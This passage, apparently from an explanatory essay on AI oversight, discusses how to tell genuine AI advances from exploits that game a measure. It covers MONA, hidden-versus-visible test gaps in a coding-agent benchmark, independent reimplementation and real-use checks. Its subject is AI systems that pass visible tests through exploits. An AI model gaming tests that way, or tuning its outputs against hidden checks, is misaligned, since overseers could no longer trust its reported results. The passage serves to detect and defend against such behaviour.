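If no check can distinguish a baffling strategy that works from a disguised exploit, the earlier threshold for unchecked acceptance applies. With the losses assumed in that example, giving up all baffling strategies is better than accepting them all when fewer than 80% of them work. If a good check exists, it is usually better to let the system produce strange outputs and check them. For example, a mathematician who can have a finished proof verified does not need a system that produces only proofs whose every step looked promising in advance.

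MONA also has a drawback that ordinary rejection lacks. An expert who rejects AI proofs can audit a sample of them later, but can't audit a strategy that MONA kept the model from learning. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025 because they thought those systems could do only limited harm. They intended it for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

### Telling an exploit from an advance

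An exploit depends on a weakness in a particular measure, so it usually fails when somebody changes the measure. *SpecBench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses this to detect exploits. The agent can see one set of tests while the evaluators keep another set hidden, and the size of the exploit is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Because of the winner's curse, even a real advance tends to score somewhat worse on a new measure than on the one used to select it. In Prasad and colleagues' experiment, about 70% of the runs without exploits did at least slightly worse on the hidden data. But on the tasks scored by accuracy, the typical drop was half a percentage point for those runs and 25 points for runs with exploits. The AI judges that labeled the runs had seen the hidden scores, so the labels and the drops are not independent, but the difference is very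 large. An expert should therefore be more concerned when a gain disappears on a new measure than when it only shrinks.

A second implementation is another useful test. If an AI-written program is faster because of a new idea, another programmer should be able to write a new program from that idea and get a similar gain. If the gain appears only in the original code, or only with the original timing software, it is probably an exploit. The second version has to be independent of the first, because similar systems can share a weakness. For example, Wang and colleagues' opponent also beat other superhuman Go programs that it had never trained against.

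The most convincing test is often to use the output for its real purpose. Someone who doubts a claimed speed-up can install the code and time the whole job, as Sakana's critics did. This takes more work than rerunning a benchmark, but it measures what the user wanted.

The result also depends on which outputs get the new test. In the earlier example, 100,000 attempts produce about 100 advances and 10 exploits. Suppose an independent test passes 95% of advances and 2% of exploits. An expert who tests only the top scorer will almost certainly test an exploit, and will usually end up with no output that passes. If the expert tests all 110, about 95 advances and an average of 0.2 exploits will pass, so a passing output chosen at random is more than 99% likely to be an advance. But if the expert picks the passing output with the highest original score, it will be an exploit about 18% of the time.

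The new test stays useful only while the search has no access to it. If developers keep adjusting a system until its outputs pass the hidden tests too, they are optimizing for those tests as well, and the expert needs another set.
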